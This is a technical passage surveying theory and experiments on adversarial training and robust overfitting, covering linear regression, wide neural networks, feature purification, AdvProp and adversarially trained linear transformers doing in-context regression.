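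Ridge regression minimises the average squared training error plus $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. For $d/n=2$ and exact labels, the theorem simplifies to

$$p = \frac{1-\lambda+S}{4}, \qquad \text{clean error} = \frac{2p^2+\lambda p}{S}, \qquad S = \sqrt{1+6\lambda+\lambda^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, this gives $S = 1.497$ and $p = 0.574$. Subtracting $p^2$ from the clean error leaves the squared perpendicular part, and the earlier formula then gives the robust error:

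| Ridge penalty | $p^2$ | $\lVert\theta_\perp\rVert^2$ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |

The penalty makes the model worse on ordinary inputs and only about 2.6% better under attack. No other ridge penalty does noticeably better under attack in this case. Donhauser and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 training points closely match the theorem.

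The exact fit becomes less useful as the number of parameters per training point grows. At $d/n = 8$, its robust error is about 1.09, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The best ridge penalty shrinks the fit almost to zero and gives an error of about 0.999, so most of the benefit of regularisation at this ratio comes from predicting values close to zero.

The result proves that robust error can rise as a model approaches a perfect fit to exact labels. It does not reproduce the experiments of Rice and colleagues, who trained on attacked images. In linear regression, training against every perturbation in a ball either introduces wrong labels or reveals the direction of $\theta^\star$ (see the previous section). Classification avoids this difficulty because a classifier only has to predict the correct sign, which it can often do for every perturbed training point.

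### Classifiers and cleaned digits

For classification, Donhauser and colleagues use logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier with a loss that falls as correct predictions become more confident. The true class is the sign of the first coordinate, and the attacker may shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon = 0.1$. If training continues without a penalty, the direction of the parameters approaches the *robust max-margin* solution, which keeps the closest training point after the attack as far as possible from the decision boundary.

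With eight parameters per training point, both ridge regularisation and early stopping gave lower clean and robust error than this solution. A norm-ball attack of this size can move about 8% of the inputs across the true boundary, so wrong labels could have caused part of the problem. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with consistent perturbations only. The robust errors were similar, and the unpenalised classifier still did worse than a regularised one.

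They conjecture that the unpenalised classifier relies on too many coordinates. A consistent attack can change a prediction by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on all coordinates except the first, so a classifier that spreads its weight widely is easy to attack. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, and moving all of them away from the boundary requires weight on many coordinates. A large ridge penalty favours a large average distance from the boundary, which a few coordinates can provide. Their simulations fit this explanation but do not prove it.

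Another of their experiments suggests that noise is not the whole problem. They flipped some training labels and trained without a ridge penalty. A moderate number of wrong labels lowered the robust error, because the classifier could no longer separate all the attacked training points and so reached a different solution. Training with the best ridge penalty still gave a lower robust error at every noise level.

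They also looked for the effect in neural networks trained on MNIST's handwritten 1s and 3s. To remove doubtful images, they trained networks of three sizes and discarded every image that any of them needed more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images. Networks stopped early still had clearly higher robust accuracy than networks trained to the end. They appear to have trained on unperturbed images, so perturbations cannot have added wrong labels. A few mislabelled digits may have passed the filter, since a large network can fit a wrong label quickly.

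### When adversarial training raises robust error

In these examples, stopping early or adding a penalty is enough to improve robustness. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) presents noiseless problems in which adversarial training itself makes a classifier less robust than ordinary training does, because the attack weakens the feature that determines the class. Adversarial training also gave a less robust result than ordinary training in the three-parameter regression when the second variance was large enough.

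Suppose we have 50 training points, and the first coordinate of each input is $6$ for one class and $-6$ for the other. The remaining 999 coordinates are standard normal and independent of the class. An attacker may shift the first coordinate by up to 4.5, which can bring it as close to zero as $1.5$ or $-1.5$ but never changes its sign. The attack is therefore consistent, although in a regression it would change the true output.

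With 999 irrelevant coordinates and only 50 points, some direction among those coordinates separates the two classes in the training set by chance. The distance it contributes, $g$, is roughly $\sqrt{999/50} \approx 4.5$. The max-margin classifier combines this accidental direction with the first coordinate and weights each by the distance it contributes. In ordinary training the first coordinate contributes 6, so the weights are in the ratio 6 to 4.5. Under attack it contributes only 1.5, so adversarial training uses the ratio 1.5 to 4.5, and the resulting classifier relies mainly on the accidental direction.

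On a new input, that direction contributes only standard normal noise. When the attacker has reduced the first coordinate to 1.5, that coordinate contributes $6 \times 1.5 = 9$ towards the correct class in the ordinary classifier, where the noise has standard deviation 4.5. In the adversarially trained classifier, it contributes only $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, with the same noise.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
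|---|---|---|
| Clean error | nearly 0% | about 2% |
| Robust error | about 2% | about 31% |

In general, let the first coordinate be $\pm r/2$, and let $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ be the attack sizes in training and testing. The robust error is then

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{test}})}{g}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. As long as there are fewer training points than irrelevant coordinates, the error grows with every increase in $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ up to $r/2$. Even training against exactly the attack used in the test does harm.

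Clarysse and colleagues explain the harm as an extreme trade-off in which adversarial training lowers a classifier's *susceptibility*, the share of inputs whose predicted class an attack can change, but raises its clean error by more. In the example above, however, susceptibility also rises, from about 2% to 31%. The attack moves the adversarially trained classifier's output only a quarter as far, but the output is also a quarter as far from zero on average, and the noise has not shrunk.

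The result requires what the paper calls a *directed attack*, one that reduces the information about the class in the input. The theorem also covers an attacker who can distribute a limited total change over all the coordinates, because the best strategy is still to change only the first. An attack confined to the irrelevant coordinates would have the opposite effect, since training against it would reduce the classifier's reliance on them.

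Directed attacks on photographs are usually visible. Clarysse and colleagues pasted pictures of land birds and water birds onto backgrounds and let the attacker darken, brighten or blur the bird. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet. In the lighting experiment, adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. With motion blur, it raised robust error with 20 images and lowered it with 50. In the 2022 version of the paper, they report the same reversal on CIFAR-10 when the attacker places a black two-by-two-pixel square anywhere in the image. Searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training raised robust error on small training sets, as the theory predicts. Early stopping did not remove the harm in the bird experiments.

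These experiments support the linear account, but only for small training sets and for attacks that hide part of the object. Rice and colleagues observed robust overfitting on full datasets with barely visible changes. In that setting, adversarial training makes models much more robust than ordinary training does.

### Label noise created by the attack

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that robust overfitting in networks comes from label noise that the perturbations themselves create. For example, a perturbed photograph of a cat may look slightly like a dog. If "cat" is now the right label with a probability of only 90%, training still treats it as certain. Dong and colleagues count this as 10% label noise, even though "cat" is still the most likely label.

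Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels after an attack of size $\epsilon$:

$$\text{label noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $q$ is the average probability of the assigned label given the original image, and $L$, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ describe how steeply and how unevenly the true label probabilities change around that image. If every original label is certain, then $q = 1$ and the only term in the bound that can be positive is zero. The bound is then uninformative, so the theorem does not apply to the noiseless problems above. It may well apply to CIFAR-10, where people sometimes disagree about a photograph's label even before an attack.

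Dong and colleagues support their argument with experiments on CIFAR-10. They attacked each of 5,000 photographs once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the altered images without further attacks. With changes of 16 brightness levels, the new network's test error rose late in training. This rise did not occur with ordinary training on the original photographs or on images with Gaussian noise, even at 80 levels. In adversarial training, robust overfitting was weaker when the attacks were smaller or when other networks confidently predicted the photographs' labels. Replacing the fixed labels of attacked images with a robust network's predicted probabilities also reduced it.

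They found another similarity to training with wrong labels. When they trained a large network for more than 1,000 epochs, the robust test error eventually fell again. Ordinary training can show the same rise and fall, known as *epoch-wise double descent*, typically when many labels are wrong.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of this evidence fits both accounts. For example, in the noiseless regression with $d/n = 2$, reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts the benefit of the best ridge penalty from about 0.020 to 0.001, so overfitting nearly vanishes for weak attacks without any change in label noise. Confidently predicted photographs have less ambiguous labels, but they are probably also easier to classify with a simple function. Training on predicted probabilities corrects overconfident labels, but it also stops a network from pushing every training image as far as possible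 from the decision boundary, which harmed robustness in noiseless logistic regression. Gaussian noise leaves most labels intact, but in linear regression fresh random noise also acts as a ridge penalty.

The experiment on fixed attacked images is better evidence for label noise, because the network overfitted under ordinary training once the images had changed. The earlier finding that people could no longer recognise about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images after an attack also suggests that label noise exists. However, the logistic regression with consistent perturbations shows that overfitting can occur without it.

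A decisive test in neural networks would use artificial images whose true label is known after any perturbation. One network would train only on perturbations that preserve the true label, and another on all perturbations of the same size, keeping the original labels. If robust test error rose late in training only for the second network, the wrong labels would be the cause. A similar rise in both would suggest that the cause is which fit training selects. In linear classification, the two kinds of training gave similar robust errors for small attacks. For large attacks, training that included perturbations that changed the true label gave the more robust unpenalised classifier, because these perturbations prevented it from fitting the training data perfectly.

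## Where neural networks depart from the linear model

The theorems about linear regression also hold for a neural network whose features stay fixed during training, as they nearly do in extremely wide networks. Ordinary networks differ from these in several ways, each of which affects the linear results differently.

### Very wide networks

In the "lazy" regime mentioned earlier, training barely moves a network's parameters from their random starting values $\theta_0$, and the output is approximately

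$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \phi(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the network's output before training, and the features $\phi(x)$ are its derivatives with respect to each parameter. The function $K(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$, called the *neural tangent kernel*, measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Each parameter has to move less to fit the data when the hidden layers are wider. With a suitable initialization and small steps, the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width, and the linear approximation becomes exact.

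With squared loss, gradient descent then ends at the perfect fit closest to $\theta_0$. Apart from the network's random initial output, the noiseless theorem therefore applies with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$ and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top]$, if some parameter vector reproduces the true function exactly.

The kernel also predicts where such networks are vulnerable. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) trained wide two-layer networks to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10. They computed attacks from the kernel and the training data, without using the trained parameters. These attacks lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and by the end of training both kinds of attack reduced it to 0%.

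### Adversarial training in the wide limit

In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) extend the theory to adversarial training. They prove that over any fixed training time, a wide, fully connected network under attack stays close to its linear approximation. To make the calculation possible, they control the attack by how fast it raises the loss instead of by limiting its size.

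Let $r$ be the list of training errors, and let $K$ now be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. For a network with one output, ordinary training with squared loss shrinks the errors according to $dr/dt = -Kr$. In Fu and Wang's linear approximation, the attack first multiplies the error on each training point by a factor of at least 1, and the network then takes a step based on these larger errors:

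$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -K M r,$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix of the factors. Adversarial training thus only changes the speed at which the model fits each training point. Suppose that two training points are unrelated, with $K$ equal to the identity matrix, and that the attack triples the error on the first. After one unit of time, ordinary training has removed 63% of both errors, while adversarial training has removed 95% of the first and 63% of the second. With more time, both methods remove both errors completely and the difference disappears.

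Fu and Wang call this disappearance *AT degeneration* and believe that it is the main cause of robust overfitting. They derive it for small attacks, but a short argument covers attacks of any strength in the linear approximation. The quantity $r^\top K^{-1}r$ falls at the rate $2r^\top Mr$, so all errors shrink to zero. Every update is a combination of the original inputs' features, and only one perfect fit can arise from such combinations. It is the one that ordinary training reaches. (Their closed formula for the path to this fit is exact only if the points' relative speeds stay constant during training.)

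This differs from the theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues, in which extra points permanently change the final fit, because in Fu and Wang's approximation a perturbed input has the same features as the original and so adds no new direction. Their limit lets both the width and the number of input coordinates grow. The norm of the inputs then keeps growing while that of the perturbations does not, and the kernel no longer distinguishes a perturbed input from its original.

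Degeneration could explain part of the decline in robustness late in training, but not the lasting effects of adversarial training. If degeneration were complete in real networks, long adversarial training would not reduce clean accuracy, and the resulting networks would not be robust. But the CIFAR-10 networks that Rice and colleagues trained to the end were still far more robust than ordinary ones, and clean accuracy also falls in networks that fit their training data.

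The speeds do matter for robustness, though. Fu and Wang designed an algorithm, Adv-NTK, that chooses how long an infinitely wide network should train on each example, so as to do well on attacked images held out for this purpose. They used 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacks of 8 brightness levels:

| Robust accuracy | Infinitely wide, ordinary training | Infinitely wide, Adv-NTK | Finite width, adversarial training |
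|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 2.8% | 23.5% | 26.9% |
| 5 fully connected layers | 4.7% | 21.9% | 21.1% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 1.3% | 26.8% | 12.6% |

The figures for the finite networks were measured at the end of training, after robust overfitting. At their best point during training, these networks were more robust than Adv-NTK, which Fu and Wang attribute to the networks' nonlinearity. With eight or ten fully connected layers, adversarial training produced networks that scored 10%, the same as guessing, so little can be concluded from Adv-NTK's advantage at those depths.

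### Features that change during training

In networks of practical size, the kernel changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked it while training a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Under adversarial training, the kernel moved further from its starting point than under ordinary training, but it stopped changing after a few epochs. Under ordinary training, it kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger.

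Linear dynamics may govern the later phase of adversarial training. If so, a linear model would be a reasonable description of that phase, but it would use features learned through adversarial training. This makes the linear account more plausible for robust overfitting, which happens late, than for the loss of clean accuracy, which may already depend on the features learned early.

Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel's predictions into parts, one for each eigenvector of $K$. The parts with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and gradient descent learns these first. Keeping only the robust parts of an ordinarily trained model produced a classifier that was either inaccurate or still open to attack.

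*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves that for some tasks no model with fixed features of this kind can be robust, while a network that learns its features can. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, of which 25 are $0.2$ or $-0.2$ and the rest are zero, and the class is the sign of their sum. A linear classifier that adds up the coordinates is always right. But an attacker can shift every coordinate by 0.0002, a change with only 2% of the input's length. This changes the sum by 2, which is enough to reverse its sign for about 95% of inputs.

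As with rounding in Nakkiran's example, a classifier can avoid this by first setting every coordinate smaller than 0.1 to zero. Only 25 coordinates then count, and an attack of the same length can change their sum by at most 0.1. The sum is always at least 0.2 away from zero, so its sign cannot change. The standard hidden unit in modern networks, which outputs zero below a threshold, can do this filtering.

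Allen-Zhu and Li study a two-layer network of such units with logistic loss. In their task, the class is an exact function of a hidden list of numbers like the one above, and the attack doesn't change this list, so the labels stay correct. After ordinary training, many units respond mainly to a single coordinate, as they should, but each also gives a tiny weight to every other coordinate. These tiny weights, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a *dense mixture*, accumulate because the sum of all coordinates is slightly correlated with the label at every training step.

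With 25 non-zero coordinates out of 10,000, the tiny weights are on the order of $25/10{,}000 = 0.0025$. The coordinates of an ordinary input typically sum to about 1 in magnitude, so the input changes the unit's response by about 0.0025 through the mixture. An attack a tenth as long as the input, spread evenly over all coordinates, changes it by 0.025. The mixture therefore hardly affects clean accuracy but makes the network vulnerable to attack.

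Allen-Zhu and Li prove that in their setting an ordinarily trained network has almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and makes the network almost perfectly robust. It changes each unit only slightly, so they call the process feature purification. They prove that the fixed-feature version of the network, whatever its parameters, has a robust error of about 50% or more against attacks that shift each coordinate by a tiny amount.

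This is consistent with the noiseless theorem, which assumes that the model can represent an accurate and robust function. It shows that fixed features may be unable to satisfy this assumption on a task where a trained network can. Fu and Wang cite a related 2022 proof by Yunjuan Wang and colleagues that two-layer networks are vulnerable to attack if they stay close to their starting parameters, although the proof covers only inputs of length 1.

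The result on feature purification also involves inductive bias, since the robust network fits the clean data just as well but ordinary training by gradient descent doesn't find it. Here, however, adversarial training corrects the bias without reducing clean accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li assume a large training set, so this agrees with the linear theory, in which the drop in clean accuracy disappears with enough data. Their theorems don't address how feature learning affects this drop when data are scarce. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a deeper network, clean accuracy was above 80% after ordinary training and above 65% after adversarial training.

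*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) describes a larger change in features than Allen-Zhu and Li do. It analyses a two-layer convolutional network on data with robust features that appear rarely and fragile features that appear densely. The network mainly learns the fragile features in ordinary training, and adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, most of each feature is already robust after ordinary training. The two papers assume different data, and it isn't clear which is closer to photographs.

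### Attacks that follow the network

The noiseless theorem covers adding a fixed list of extra points, whereas adversarial training computes new attacks as the model changes. In linear regression with consistent perturbations, the final fit is the same either way if training starts at zero and ends with a model that fits every allowed perturbation. Each update adds a combination of perturbed inputs, so the result is the shortest vector that fits them all, which is also the result of adding every perturbation at the start.

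This argument fails for a neural network because the features of an attacked image depend on the network's current parameters as well as on the attack. Two training runs that use the same attacks in a different order can therefore end with different features. The number of rounds also has no limit, unlike in a linear model, because a network that resists all earlier attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

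A fixed list may still be a good approximation to the first round. In Allen-Zhu and Li's task, one attack direction, chosen in advance, fools the ordinarily trained network on almost every input. The kernel attacks on wide networks also need no access to the trained model. To measure the effect of the later rounds, one could save the attacked images from a complete run of adversarial training, train a new network on this fixed set, and compare the two networks' clean accuracy. The linear theory predicts no difference. Dong and colleagues trained new networks on fixed attacked images, but they attacked each image only once and were studying overfitting.

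### Losses for classification

Image classifiers usually train with a loss that rewards confident correct answers rather than exact output values. With logistic loss, a linear classifier approaches the max-margin solution described earlier. The size of a consistent perturbation therefore affects the final fit, which it doesn't in regression.

In the three-parameter example, suppose the training point $(0,0,1)$ belongs to the positive class and the attacker can add $t(1,1,-1)$ for any $t$ between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. In regression, every positive $\tau$ gives the augmented estimator $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. A classifier only has to keep all the perturbed points on the correct side of the boundary, as far from it as possible. If $\tau$ is at most $\tfrac13$, the perturbed point closest to the boundary is $(\tau,\tau,1-\tau)$, and the best parameters point in its direction. At $\tau=\tfrac13$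 this is the direction of the augmented estimator, and it stays the same for larger $\tau$.

With Gaussian test inputs and variances of 1, 10 and 1, the classifier makes these errors:

| Attack limit $\tau$ | Direction of the parameters | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,\,0,\,1)$ | 25.0% |
| 0.1 | $(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$ | 23.6% |
| 0.2 | $(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.8)$ | 26.2% |
| ⅓ or more | $(1,\,1,\,2)$ | 31.5% |

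Weak attacks improve clean accuracy slightly, and attacks with $\tau$ above $\tfrac16$ reduce it. Correctly labelled points can therefore still do harm after the change of loss, but the amount of harm now depends on the attack. This fits CIFAR-10 better than the regression result does, since stronger attacks reduce clean accuracy more there. However, the example has only three parameters. A deep network's logistic loss also favours large margins, but its features change at the same time, so this calculation cannot predict how much accuracy the network loses.

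### What would count as the covariance

In linear regression, the harm comes from a mismatch between the norm training minimises and the covariance $\Sigma$. Both the norm and the covariance are also well defined for a very wide network. The non-zero eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, divided by the number of training points, equal those of the estimate of $\Sigma$ from the training set. The eigenvalues Tsilivis and Kempe measured are therefore related to the theorem, although they do not make this connection.

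When features change during training, $\Sigma$ could be based on the kernel features at the start of training, at the end of ordinary training or at the end of adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the last two differ greatly, with the 20 largest eigenvalues accounting for a greater share of the kernel after adversarial training. The noiseless theorem compares two fits that use the same features and the same $\Sigma$, so it gives no formula for comparing an ordinarily trained network with an adversarially trained one.

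One could also use the outputs of a hidden layer, but many image networks rescale features inside their layers through *batch normalisation*, which uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images to put each feature on a common scale. A similar rescaling changes the result in the three-parameter regression. If we divide each input coordinate by its standard deviation before training, $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix and the augmented estimator's clean error falls from 2.75 to 1/11, the same as with robust self-training.

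Adversarial training still lowers the clean accuracy of networks with batch normalisation. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained one such network, EfficientNet-B3, on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 81.7% after ordinary training and 78.2% after training only on attacked images. This is not decisive evidence against the linear explanation, because batch normalisation equalises the variances of features but doesn't remove the correlations between them.

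Raghunathan and colleagues give only indirect evidence that their explanation holds in real networks. Adversarial training raises clean error less when more labelled data or unlabelled images are added, but other explanations could predict both effects. Very wide networks would allow a more direct test. One could calculate the kernel's fit to a set of photographs with and without their perturbed versions, and check whether the predicted change in clean error matches the change in trained networks as their width is reduced. If the two matched only at very large widths, feature learning would probably explain the mismatch in narrower networks.

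### AdvProp

Xie and colleagues also found a way to use adversarial images to improve clean accuracy. They suspected that the main problem was mixing adversarial and clean images. The two kinds have different feature means and variances, so shared batch normalisation would use values that suit neither.

In one experiment, networks trained on attacked images for 175 epochs and then on ordinary images for the rest of training. EfficientNet-B3 recovered to 81.5% accuracy, just below its accuracy with ordinary training. The larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training.

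This recovery is hard to explain in noiseless linear regression. An augmented estimator already fits the original data perfectly, so further training on those data changes nothing. The most likely reason for the difference is that the ImageNet networks had not fitted the ordinary training images perfectly, so the theorem's assumption of a perfect fit did not hold.

Their main method, AdvProp, trains on ordinary and attacked images together but gives each kind its own batch normalisation. All the other parameters are shared. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation for ordinary images. These were the results for EfficientNet-B7:

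| Test images | Change with AdvProp |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | accuracy 84.5% → 85.2% |
| Unusually hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | accuracy up 7.0 points, to 44.7% |
| Altered textures (Stylized-ImageNet) | accuracy up 4.8 points, to 26.6% |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions (ImageNet-C) | error score down 6.5 points, to 52.9% |

The gain on ordinary images was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones. These figures are probably slightly too high, because Xie and colleagues report the best of several attack strengths for each network. AdvProp also requires a lot of computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) presents a version that needs a seventh as much, and reports that the original method's accuracy falls to 66.8% when its training is cut to 15 epochs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021)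 lists other methods that use adversarial images to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

The linear theory permits a gain of this kind. Correctly labelled extra points can lower the clean error, as they did when the second parameter of the three-parameter example was 0.5. The theory can also illustrate, loosely, how separate normalisation might turn an increase in clean error into a decrease. Suppose we divide the second coordinate by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{10}$, for the extra point $(1,1,0)$ only. The shortest fit is then about $(0.91, 0.29, 1)$. Its clean error is 0.83, compared with 1 for the standard estimator and 2.75 for the usual augmented estimator. The rescaling helps partly because the true second parameter is zero, so the label remains correct.

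But the theory does not predict that AdvProp would help on ImageNet or that larger networks would benefit more. Xie and colleagues' explanation, a mismatch between the statistics of clean and adversarial images, also has no counterpart in the noiseless theorem, where the augmented estimator depends on which extra points are added but not on how often they appear.

AdvProp also avoids the trade-off in the theorem. The normalisation layers used at test time never processed attacked images during training, so training did not require the test-time network's predictions to stay the same under attack. In the regression problem, that requirement is partly what moves the augmented estimator away from the standard one. AdvProp's higher clean accuracy therefore shows that attacked images contain useful information, but not that a single network can be both more accurate and robust to attacks.

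## Linear regression tasks inside a prompt as a model of language models

A language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning* and also study it with noiseless linear regression. The prompt lists pairs $(x_1, w^\top x_1), \dots, (x_N, w^\top x_N)$ followed by a new input $x_q$. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, must predict $w^\top x_q$.

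Training uses many prompts, each with its own random $w$, so the transformer learns a procedure for estimating $w$ from examples, not any particular $w$. The adversary alters the prompt, so the altered points are part of the input and don't constrain the parameters as altered points do in the theorems of Raghunathan and colleagues. Their formula for the change in clean error therefore does not apply here.

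### What one layer computes

Theorists usually simplify the transformer to a single layer without its main nonlinearity. After training, the prediction of this *linear transformer* is

$$\hat y = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,x_i^\top W x_q,$$

where $W$ is the learned matrix. It is an average of the labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. As Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, explain, this amounts to one step of gradient descent on the examples, with $W$ in the role of the step size. In the earlier two-parameter problem, the first step from zero gave $(0.5, 1)$. A linear transformer with $W = 0.1\,I$ makes the same predictions from a prompt that contains only the point $(1,2)$ with label 5.

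If each input and $w$ have $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, training ends at $W = aI$ with $a = N/(N+d+1)$. For $d = 20$ and $N = 40$, the average clean error is 6.9, compared with 20 for always predicting zero. Least squares would have no error, because 40 exact labels are enough to determine 20 parameters. The noiseless regressions in earlier sections could represent the true function, but a single gradient step usually can't reach it, even with exact labels.

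### Training against altered examples

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) add an adversary to this problem in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*. They append a suffix of $M$ further examples to the prompt, and the adversary may move each of their inputs by up to $\epsilon$ in Euclidean length without changing the labels. As in norm-ball training of a single regression, most altered examples therefore have wrong labels. They assume that $\epsilon$ is of order $\sqrt d$, roughly the length of a typical input. With $d = 20$ and $\epsilon = \sqrt{20}$, a label can be wrong by about 20, while a typical label is about 4.5 in size.

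For the linear transformer above, the worst-case squared error is

$$\Big(|\hat y - w^\top x_q| + \frac{\epsilon}{N+M}\,\|Wx_q\|\sum_{\text{suffix}}|y_i|\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction before the inputs move. This has the same form as the worst-case loss of a single regression, and it also rewards a smaller response to the data. Fu and colleagues minimise an upper bound on its average. With independent standard normal inputs and $n = N+M$, the solution is again $W = aI$, now with

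$$a = \frac{1}{\dfrac{n+d+1}{n} + \epsilon^2 d\,\dfrac{M^2}{n^2}}.$$

For $d = 20$, $N = 40$ and $\epsilon = \sqrt{20}$, this gives the following clean errors on prompts of 40 unaltered examples:

| Suffix length in training | $a$ | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 17.8 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 19.1 |

Adversarial training makes this model robust by teaching it to ignore the prompt. Minimising the worst-case loss itself, instead of the upper bound, would have an even stronger effect. In this example, it would make $a$ exactly zero for any suffix of four or more examples.

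The main theoretical result concerns a model that trains on suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and then faces suffixes of length $M_{\text{test}}$. If neither is much longer than the original prompt, Fu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{robust error} \le O(d) + O\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big) + O\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big).$$

The last term stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows like the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$, so training on suffixes twice as long would compensate for attacks four times as long.

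This guarantee is weak because the full bound for standard normal inputs is never below $2d$ in the paper's units (half the squared error). A model that always predicts zero has an error of $d/2$ under any attack, so the bound doesn't imply that the trained model does any better. The square-root rule also keeps the last term constant but doesn't make it small. With $M_{\text{test}} = N$ and $M_{\text{train}} = \sqrt N$, that term is of order $N^2$.

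Exact labels matter less to this proof than to the theorem about extra points. Because the labels are exact, Fu and colleagues can replace each original label with $w^\top x$, and the averages then depend only on the covariance of the inputs. Label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ would add $\sigma^2/n$ to the first term of the denominator of $a$ and change $d$ to $d+\sigma^2$ in the second. For a suffix of five examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this lowers $a$ only from 0.156 to 0.150.

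### Larger transformers on the same task

Anwar and colleagues prove that an adversary who can change one example in the prompt by any amount can force a one-layer linear transformer to make any prediction. This is possible because the prediction is a sum over the examples, with no limit on how much each one contributes. The proof uses noiseless labels only to describe the trained weights. Given those weights, the argument holds for any labels in the prompt.

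They also trained eight-layer transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on prompts of 40 examples with 20 coordinates each. These models were also vulnerable after ordinary training, but adversarial training made them much less so. Models trained against changes to three examples also resisted changes to seven, especially when the adversary altered inputs. Adversarially fine-tuning an ordinarily trained model worked about as well as adversarial training from the start and took a fifth as many adversarial steps.

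Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy very slightly for attacks on inputs and moderately for attacks on labels. These results are quite unlike those in the one-layer table, though the two adversaries also differ. Exact labels may help, because they make a much better defence possible. If an adversary changes $k$ of the 40 examples, the true $w$ still fits at least $40-k$ of them exactly, while any other vector fits at most $19+k$. With up to ten altered examples, one could in principle recover $w$ by searching for the vector that fits the most examples, without losing clean accuracy. With noisy labels, no vector would fit exactly, and small alterations would be hard to detect. Nobody has shown that the trained transformers do anything like this search.

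Anwar and colleagues have evidence that larger transformers are not running gradient descent or least squares. Altered prompts that steered the one-layer model to a chosen wrong answer also made the larger models inaccurate, but did not steer them to that answer. The larger models' predictions also differed more from those of least squares as the adversary's target moved further from the truth. Even two large transformers that differed only in their random initialization often reacted differently to the same altered prompt. This evidence is indirect because it compares outputs, not internal computations, but it makes the one-layer formula a doubtful guide to larger transformers, even on linear regression.

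Longer prompts protected the GPT-2-style models when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when their proportion was fixed. The formula for $a$ agrees with the experiments on this point, since it depends on the attack through the proportion $M/n$.

### Clean examples and an attacked query

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026), Kumano lets the adversary change the new input but not the examples in the prompt. Kumano studies whether a model trained adversarially on many tasks can be robust on a new one without further adversarial training. Kumano and others had studied this question for a single layer in an earlier paper, but they bounded only the average margin of the predictions, which does not determine robust accuracy.

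The tasks are classification problems with labels $y = \pm1$. Apart from a random rotation for each task, the inputs of a class follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The two classes overlap, so the labels are not an exact function of the inputs. Kumano shows that the best robust classifier for the unrotated inputs has the weights

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack's size. A linear transformer with enough layers can compute this classifier from the examples in its prompt. The number of layers it needs is at most the number of distinct variances among the directions that carry information about the class.

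With $T$ training tasks and $N$ examples per prompt, adversarial training comes within order $1/\sqrt T + 1/N$ of the lowest possible robust error. Ordinary training does not reach that minimum even with unlimited data, unless the informative directions all have the same variance.

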